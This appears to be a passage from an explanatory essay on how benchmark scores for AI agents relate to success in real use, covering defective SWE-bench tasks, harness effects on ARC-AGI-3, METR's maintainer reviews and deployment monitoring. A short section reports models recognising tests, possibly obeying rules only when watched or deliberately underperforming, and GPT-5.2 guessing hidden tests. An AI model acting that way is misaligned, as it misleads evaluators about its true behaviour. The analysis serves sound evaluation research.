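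Researchers can also detect reliance on familiar questions by altering them. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. All the models did worse when only the numbers changed, although the strongest lost little. Adding a statement that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer reduced accuracy by up to 65%.

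In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) altered 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, so that the original method no longer worked. Among the reasoning models they tested, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 16 percentage points lower on the altered problems, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 13 points lower. Some errors came from applying the familiar method anyway. But such changes can also make a problem harder for someone who has never seen the original, so memory doesn't explain the whole drop.

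Models have improved greatly since then, and the drops may be smaller now. In August 2026, Patel and colleagues still considered such alterations a useful way to make problems harder. One of their problems adds weight limits to the puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, which makes the textbook answer wrong. If the manager's task looks like a well-known one but has an unusual condition, she should not assume it has the success rate of the familiar version.

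### Defective tasks

Contamination raises scores, but some tests lower them by rejecting correct work. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious defects in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

In 49 of these, the tests required implementation details that the problem statement didn't mention. For instance, one set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails. In 26 others, the tests checked behaviour beyond what the problem statement described. One of these tasks came from a code change that fixed three problems, but the description mentions only one of them. The remaining seven had other defects.

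The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI examined, which it chose because a model often failed them. The 82 defective tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and the 362 tasks OpenAI did not examine may contain more defects. These are especially likely to include tests that accept incorrect work, since a model would appear to solve those tasks.

Reviewers also disagree about what counts as a defect. Brand and Denain had earlier examined 40 of the tasks that none of five leading systems could solve. They judged only 14 of the 40 (35%) invalid, although they described their standard as strict. From this they estimated that 5–10% of the benchmark was defective.

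The effect on a score depends on how many defective tasks a system passes. Suppose the manager's 500 tasks had 82 such defects.

| Defective tasks passed | Sound tasks passed | Pass rate on sound tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 82 | 300 of 418 | 72% |
| 31 of 82 | 269 of 418 | 64% |
| All 82 | 218 of 418 | 52% |

The same 60% score can thus underestimate or overestimate the success rate on sound tasks. The evaluator needs the result for each task to find out which.

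Removing the defective tasks also makes the mix easier on average, because they come from the harder part of the benchmark. If the 138 were all the tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, a newer system could clearly improve on o3 in only 56 apparently sound tasks. A high pass rate on the 418 tasks left after the removal would be weak evidence that a system can do difficult work.

In its February report, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation in July after a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as potentially broken. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement, confirming 200 as broken (27.4% of all public tasks). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI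 estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

This audit covered both tests that reject correct fixes, as in the earlier benchmark, and tests that check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers considered lenient tests the most common issue in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, while the agents put the share at 4.1%. Nobody reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks by hand, so these counts leave out any defects that the filter missed.

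Systems can pass broken tasks. The best system's pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%, or about 587 of 731 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so that system must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Lenient tests can explain at most about 69 of those passes. For the rest, the system may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the solution. Its success rate on the sound tasks could be anywhere from 70%, if it passed every broken task, to 100%.

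These defects also affect the prediction experiments described earlier, because Ge and colleagues trained their predictors on results from both benchmarks. The predictors may have learned partly to recognise tests that reject correct work, which would help explain why they improved so much when the rating models could read the tests. Recognising such tests would not help predict success on tasks that a human will review.

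### One model under two harnesses

A harness is the software that runs a model through a benchmark, and for an agent it also serves as the scaffold. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compared two harnesses using the same model and the same semi-private games. The games have no instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error.

The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations (OpenAI calls this summarising compaction). ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort.

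| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely quoted 62.7% and 99.9% are the best results under each harness, but they were reached at different effort levels. At maximum effort, changing only the harness added 36 points. The adapter also cost less at every effort level.

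These percentages measure how efficiently the model acts compared with people, not how often it passes. So even for a new game of the same kind, the manager can't use 0.627 as her credence that Astra will complete it.

OpenAI had already run a similar experiment on GPT-5.6 Sol, described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at every turn. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction instead of dropping old messages raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI reports only the combined effect, not how much each setting contributed.

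It is less clear that the settings changed the ranking. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, but Sol's score is from the public games and Opus 5's is from the semi-private ones, on which Sol had done worse. If the settings had nearly tripled Sol's semi-private score too, it would have risen from 7.8% to about 22%, still below Opus 5. However, the interface ARC Prize used for OpenAI's models may have lacked features that Anthropic's already offered, which would have put Sol at a disadvantage.

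TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that Astra's 62.7% should be compared with Sol's 7.8%, since both come from the Standard harness. That comparison shows a large improvement under one set of conditions, but not what either model can do with better supporting software. TNW also reports that Opus 5 cleared every level using a harness that Nvidia built, so the gap between Opus 5 and Astra under the Standard harness may largely disappear when each has software suited to it.

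The manager needs the result from the set-up closest to her own. If she uses OpenAI's coding product, which retains reasoning and uses compaction, the adapter is the better guide. If her firm's software discards the model's reasoning between steps, the Standard harness may be closer. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings that are available to every customer, but not a harness built around knowledge of the benchmark. A gain from general settings may carry over to office work, but one from software written for these games probably won't.

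### Models that recognise a test

Systems can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and changing the questions doesn't remove this difference between benchmark and use. In its reasoning on the Django task, GPT-5.2 mentioned hidden tests that would check the new behaviour. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish test transcripts from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. This matters most for tests of behaviour, such as whether a model obeys a rule, because the model may obey the rule when it detects a test and break it otherwise. Recognising a test doesn't give a model the skill to fix a difficult bug, but it can still affect the pass rate if the model deliberately performs badly, or if it guesses what the hidden tests check, as GPT-5.2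 seems to have done. Unless there is evidence of either, the manager should worry less about this than about the mix of tasks or the scaffold.

### Lower scores and changed rankings

Harder questions tend to lower every system's score without changing the ranking, as happened with ImageNetV2. Suppose, in an item response model, that each new question is 0.5 harder on the log-odds scale. On a typical question, a system with a 0.80 chance of success falls to 0.71, and one with a 0.60 chance falls to 0.48, so the gap between them grows from 20 to 23 percentage points. This agrees with Recht and colleagues' finding that gains on the old images came with larger gains on the new ones.

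A stricter grader seems to have a similar effect. Patel and colleagues had five language models grade the same answers. The graders' average leniency differed by up to 8.2 percentage points, but the rankings they produced were almost identical, with an average rank correlation of 0.996. All five used the same written criteria, so a colleague with other priorities might not agree with them.

Exposure to the questions varies between developers, so it can change how systems rank. A new mix of tasks can also change the ranking if the systems have different strengths. A new set-up often affects systems unequally. Brand and Denain report that Claude 3.7 gained 8 points on SWE-bench Verified from a custom scaffold. A version of DeepSeek's R1 scored 33% with their tools and 57.6% with a scaffold that DeepSeek chose.

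Someone choosing between two agents can therefore rely on a benchmark whose questions are somewhat too easy or too hard, provided that neither agent has seen them and the set-up is similar. But deciding whether to hand over a task requires the actual probability of success, and any of these changes can make the benchmark's estimate of it wrong.

### Tasks that re-tests leave out

A new set of questions collected in the same way as the old one leaves out the same kinds of task. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from code changes that project maintainers accepted and that included tests. Annotators then removed over two thirds of the candidates, often because the description was unclear or the tests were unsuitable. Brand and Denain note that the remaining problems are clearly written and have a definite solution, unlike much of an engineer's daily work. If researchers collected 500 fresh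 tasks in the same way and the agent again solved 60%, the manager would have good evidence against contamination, but she would learn nothing more about how the agent handles vague requests.

Re-tests that change one thing at a time can also mislead evaluators about what happens when several things change together, because the effect of one change can depend on another. Moving Astra from no reasoning to maximum effort added 27.5 points with the Standard harness but only 1.9 with the Provider Adapter, partly because the score with the adapter was already close to 100%.

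The manager's work may differ from the benchmark in its mix of tasks, its scaffold and the clarity of its requests all at once, so she can't simply subtract the drop found in each experiment from 60%. The random sample from her own backlog, suggested earlier, is a more direct test, as long as she uses her own set-up and the colleagues who would normally review the work decide what counts as a success.

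## Observation in use: benchmark success against success for real users

An agent's chance of success on the same task can change when a colleague judges the work instead of automatic tests. In March 2026 METR measured this change for SWE-bench Verified by asking maintainers of the benchmark's software projects whether they would accept the agents' work.

### Maintainers as graders

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. These projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had once merged into their main code. METR didn't tell them who had written which patch.

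The maintainers judged each patch as they would in their normal work, with two exceptions. They couldn't run the project's automatic checks, and METR asked them to ignore missing tests because nobody had prompted the agents to write any. In the main analysis, METR counted a patch as rejected if it failed the benchmark's own tests.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches. METR treated this as a measure of noise in reviewing and divided the agents' merge rates by 0.68. The adjusted merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would still have failed review. The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches ranged from verbose code that ignored the project's standards to code that broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem.

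### From a 60% score to a merged patch

If the manager needs her reviewer to accept the work, she can split her credence into two factors:

P(merge) = P(pass) × P(merge given pass).

Before the adjustment, merge rates in METR's study were roughly one third to one half of the test scores. A test score of 60% therefore implies a merge rate of roughly 20% (0.60 × 1/3) to 30% (0.60 × 1/2).

Dividing by 0.68 raises this range to between 29% and 44%, but the manager should use the lower, unadjusted range for a particular patch, because her reviewer's inconsistency will help decide the outcome. The adjusted range is for comparing agents with people, and it depends on just 47 human patches. The 95% interval for the 68% is about 13 points either side, and METR didn't include this uncertainty in its results.

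The product also leaves out good patches that the tests reject, so the complete formula adds P(fail) × P(merge given fail). METR had maintainers review failed patches for 27 tasks and found one task on which the tests had rejected valid work. A rate of 1 in 27 would add 0.40 × 0.037, or 1.5 points. But the 95% interval for that rate reaches 19%, which would add almost 8 points, and METR didn't choose the 27 tasks at random. OpenAI's audit of defective tests in the same benchmark is another reason not to treat this term as zero.

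The estimate depends heavily on what the manager counts as success. METR also asked how far along each patch was towards being acceptable. If "more than 80% of the way" is good enough, the average unadjusted gap shrinks from 34.9 to 23.8 percentage points, and a 60% score translates to about a 36% chance of success instead of 25%. This looser standard would suit someone who is happy to finish the work herself.

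The adjusted gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so the data can't separate the effect of the reviewer's strictness from that of the project's standards. A manager who knows her own reviewer is strict has a reason to go below 0.20.

METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems with code quality, and it doesn't claim that the agents have reached a limit of capability. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after comments. If one round of comments fixed half of the patches that passed the tests but failed review, the manager's 25% would rise to more than 40%. The study covers a single benchmark and scaffold, and its newest model dates from 2025, so the gap may be different for current agents. METR found only weak evidence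 about whether the gap was growing or shrinking.

### Chatbots with and without their users

A maintainer only judges the finished work, but someone who consults a chatbot also decides what to tell it and which parts of the answer to believe. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. The study gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked which conditions might be relevant and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

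The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Alone: named a relevant condition | Alone: chose the right action | With a user: a relevant condition came up |
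|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

People who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and worse at naming conditions.

The last column of the table helps to locate the losses. Some occurred before the model had all the information it needed. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information. Others occurred later, since relevant conditions appeared in users' final answers only about half as often as in the conversations. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that users then listed, 39% were correct, so users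 chose among the suggestions little better than at random.

A test that leaves out the user therefore measures success on a different task, in which someone has already selected the facts and nobody has to interpret the reply. There is no standard correction for this difference. In this study, adding the user lowered the success rate by about 60 percentage points for naming conditions but only about 12 for choosing an action.

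Two common substitutes for real users predicted these results poorly. One was a set of 236 questions from medical licensing exams, matched to the conditions in the scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while its users scored below 20%. The other was a language model that played the patient. Simulated patients did better than people, scoring 61% on conditions and 57% on actions. They also varied much less than people did. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. An evaluator who relied on simulations would therefore conclude that a scenario's outcome is almost fixed, when it depends on the user.

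The conversations took place between August and October 2024, and newer models would probably do better when tested without users. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether that would help the people using them. The participants were also imagining symptoms they had read about, which may be easier or harder to describe than their own.

One pair of users sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage. One received advice from the model to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room. Rabanser and colleagues tested this kind of sensitivity to wording on two agent benchmarks by running each task with five rewordings that kept the meaning. Many agents did worse with the new wording, although most handled tool failures and changed data formats well. In a comment to NIST on an earlier version of the study, with 14 models and over 500 benchmark runs,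 Princeton University described the findings as consistent with field reports of a gap between benchmarks and use. The current version covers 15 models and found only small gains in reliability over 24 months of releases. Because these are benchmark results, they indicate one way real use can go wrong but not how often it does.

Rabanser and colleagues also argue that an agent with a 90% success rate may be a good assistant, because a person who reviews its work can catch the failures, but unacceptable without supervision. Human review is a safeguard only where the reviewer can tell good output from bad, which METR's maintainers could do but the people in the medical study mostly couldn't.

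### Replaying real conversations before release

Developers can get closer to real use by testing a new model on requests that people have already made. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI with past ChatGPT conversations. They removed identifying information, cut each conversation off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model then counted how often the replies contained various kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the researchers measured the same rates in real conversations.

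The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. For GPT-5.4, forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour were fixed before the outcomes were examined. The usual alternative to replays is to test on prompts that caused trouble before. When both methods covered a kind of misbehaviour and its frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

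Predicting the rate itself was harder. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five, and the worst was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues also compared their method with a forecast that each rate would match the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, the replays did better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but their average score was no better. They helped mainly where the rate had changed.

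Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay and the real set-up, such as tools that responded differently, rather than from changes in what people asked. With a perfect copy of the set-up, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The software around a model also made a large difference in the experiments on harnesses.

The study measures rare misbehaviour in single replies, not success at tasks, so it doesn't directly estimate how well a benchmark pass rate predicts success for real users. But the manager can use the same method. If she has 50 finished tasks whose correct results she knows, she can run the agent on the original requests and have her usual reviewer judge the output. She should make sure the agent can't find the finished solutions in the files it works with.

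She can also test on current work. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes two common ways to do this. In a shadow deployment, the new system works on real requests but nobody receives its output. In a canary release, it handles a small share of real requests, and the developers compare its quality and cost with the old system's. Companies use both because tests before release can't fully predict how a system will behave.

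### Failures nobody records

Once an agent is in regular use, its record should be the best evidence about the next task, but that record is often incomplete. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report, draws on the experience of about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies, and on a review of 87 papers. It contains no measurements of its own, but it describes several reasons why evaluators don't know how often a deployed system succeeds.

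The correct answer may arrive late, cost too much to establish, or never become known. Users tend to ignore requests for feedback or answer only when they are unhappy. Some employees use AI through personal accounts that their employer can't see. Rao and colleagues also quote a call for evaluators to compare results from before and after deployment, so that each kind of evaluation can improve the other.

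Missing records can bias the success rate in either direction. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks, and people log every success but only half of the failures, because they quietly redo the rest themselves. The log then has 60 successes and 20 failures, a rate of 75%. Suppose instead that the only data come from a feedback form, which people fill in after 10% of successes and 50% of failures. The form records 6 successes and 20 failures, a rate of 23%. In general,

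recorded odds = true odds × (share of successes recorded/share of failures recorded).

More data of the same kind won't remove the bias. The manager can correct it by choosing 30 tasks at random from everything the agent attempted and finding out what happened to each. She should choose tasks that are at least a few weeks old, because a failure that takes a month to discover counts as a success until then.

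### Tasks people choose to hand over

Even a complete record covers only the tasks that someone gave to the agent. Suppose the manager's team has 100 tasks and gives the agent the 40 that look most suitable. The agent completes 32 of them, a local success rate of 80%. For another task that the team would also have handed over, 0.80 is a sensible credence and a better guide than the benchmark's 60%. But the manager can infer very little from that rate about the 60 tasks the team kept. The agent might have completed none or all of them, so its success rate on all 100 tasks could be anywhere from 32% to 92%.

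Selection can also make the local rate lower than the rate for typical work, for example if people turn to the agent only after getting stuck on a task themselves.

These habits change, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that how a firm routes tasks to models can affect both how reviewers behave and what kinds of task people submit. After an upgrade, for example, the team may hand over harder tasks, and the success rate may stay at 80% even though the agent has improved. The rate may also rise without any improvement in the agent, because people have learned which tasks to avoid. The same work recommends logging the reason for each routing decision so that later analysis can account for the selection, but adds that demand that nobody observed can't be reconstructed from logs.

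The manager could learn more by picking 12 of the 60 kept tasks at random and running the agent on them in the background while her team does the work as usual. If the agent completes 3 of the 12 (25%), her estimate for the whole workload is 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.47. The 25% is rough, with a standard error of about 13 points, but it is enough to show that she shouldn't expect 80% if she hands over everything.

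### When local results take over

The beta prior from the theory of exchangeable tasks gives the manager a way to combine the benchmark with her own results. Suppose she treats the benchmark as worth ten of her own tasks at 60%, which is six successes and four failures. The agent then succeeds on 7 of 20 local tasks. Her credence for the next one is

(6 + 7)/(10 + 20) = 13/30 = 0.43.

The table shows how the answer depends on the weight she gives the benchmark. The last column gives the answer if she continues to 100 local tasks and the success rate stays at 35%.

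| Benchmark counts as | After 7 of 20 | After 35 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 local tasks | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 10 local tasks | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| 50 local tasks | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| 500 local tasks | 0.59 | 0.56 |

A benchmark of 500 tasks counts as 500 observations for a user only if her tasks, set-up and reviewer are interchangeable with the benchmark's. If they were, she would hardly need results of her own.

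Before she concludes from her low local rate that the benchmark is unreliable, she should check how many of her 20 tasks were short and how many were long. If 6 were short and 14 were long, reweighting the benchmark's results to match that mix predicts exactly the 35% she got. For a task she has read, the benchmark's rate for tasks of that length would then be a better estimate than 0.43.

### Setting the weight

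The weight should reflect how far local success rates tend to differ from benchmark rates. She can calculate it with the partial-pooling formula for K, replacing τ with σ, the standard deviation of those differences. For a benchmark rate of 60%, a σ of 5 percentage points gives a weight of 95 tasks, 15 points gives about 10, and 30 points gives about 2. The size of the benchmark matters much less. If a benchmark with unlimited tasks counts as much as 10 local tasks, one with 50 tasks still counts as much as 8.

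Ideally the manager would estimate σ from earlier agents for which she has both rates. Without such a history, she can use METR's three projects as a rough guide. With sampling error removed, the gaps between test scores and adjusted merge rates have a standard deviation of about 12 points across the projects. At an adjusted merge rate of around 36%, that corresponds to a weight of about 14. Three projects are far too few to determine the weight precisely, but they suggest it is nearer to 10 than to 500.

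If she can predict how her tasks will differ from the benchmark, she should change the prior's centre and keep its weight the same. For example, if the benchmark used automatic tests but her colleagues will review the work, METR's results suggest centring the prior on about 25% instead of 60%. With the same weight of ten tasks, 7 successes in 20 would then give an estimate of (2.5 + 7)/30 = 0.32.

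If she doesn't know whether the benchmark is nearly right for her work or almost irrelevant to it, she can divide her credence equally between two priors. One treats the benchmark as equivalent to 100 tasks with a 60% success rate, and the other is uniform. Exactly 7 successes in 20 has a probability of 0.020 under the first and 0.048 under the second, so her credence in the first falls from 0.50 to 0.30. Her probability of success on the next task is the weighted average of their updated predictions, 0.30 × 0.56 + 0.70 × 0.36 = 0.42. If the agent had succeeded on 12 of the 20, her credence in the first prior would have risen to almost 0.8. With this method, the benchmark's weight depends on the local results, but she should choose both priors before she sees those results.

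When the developer replaces the model, the local record describes an older system. The strong performance of unchanged rates in the study by Williams and colleagues suggests that the record is still useful. One simple compromise is to count each old result as half a result. The 7 successes in 20 become 3.5 in 10, and with the original prior her credence for the new version starts at (6 + 3.5)/20, or about 0.48. If the new version behaves very differently, 20 or 30 new local results will outweigh both the old record and the benchmark.
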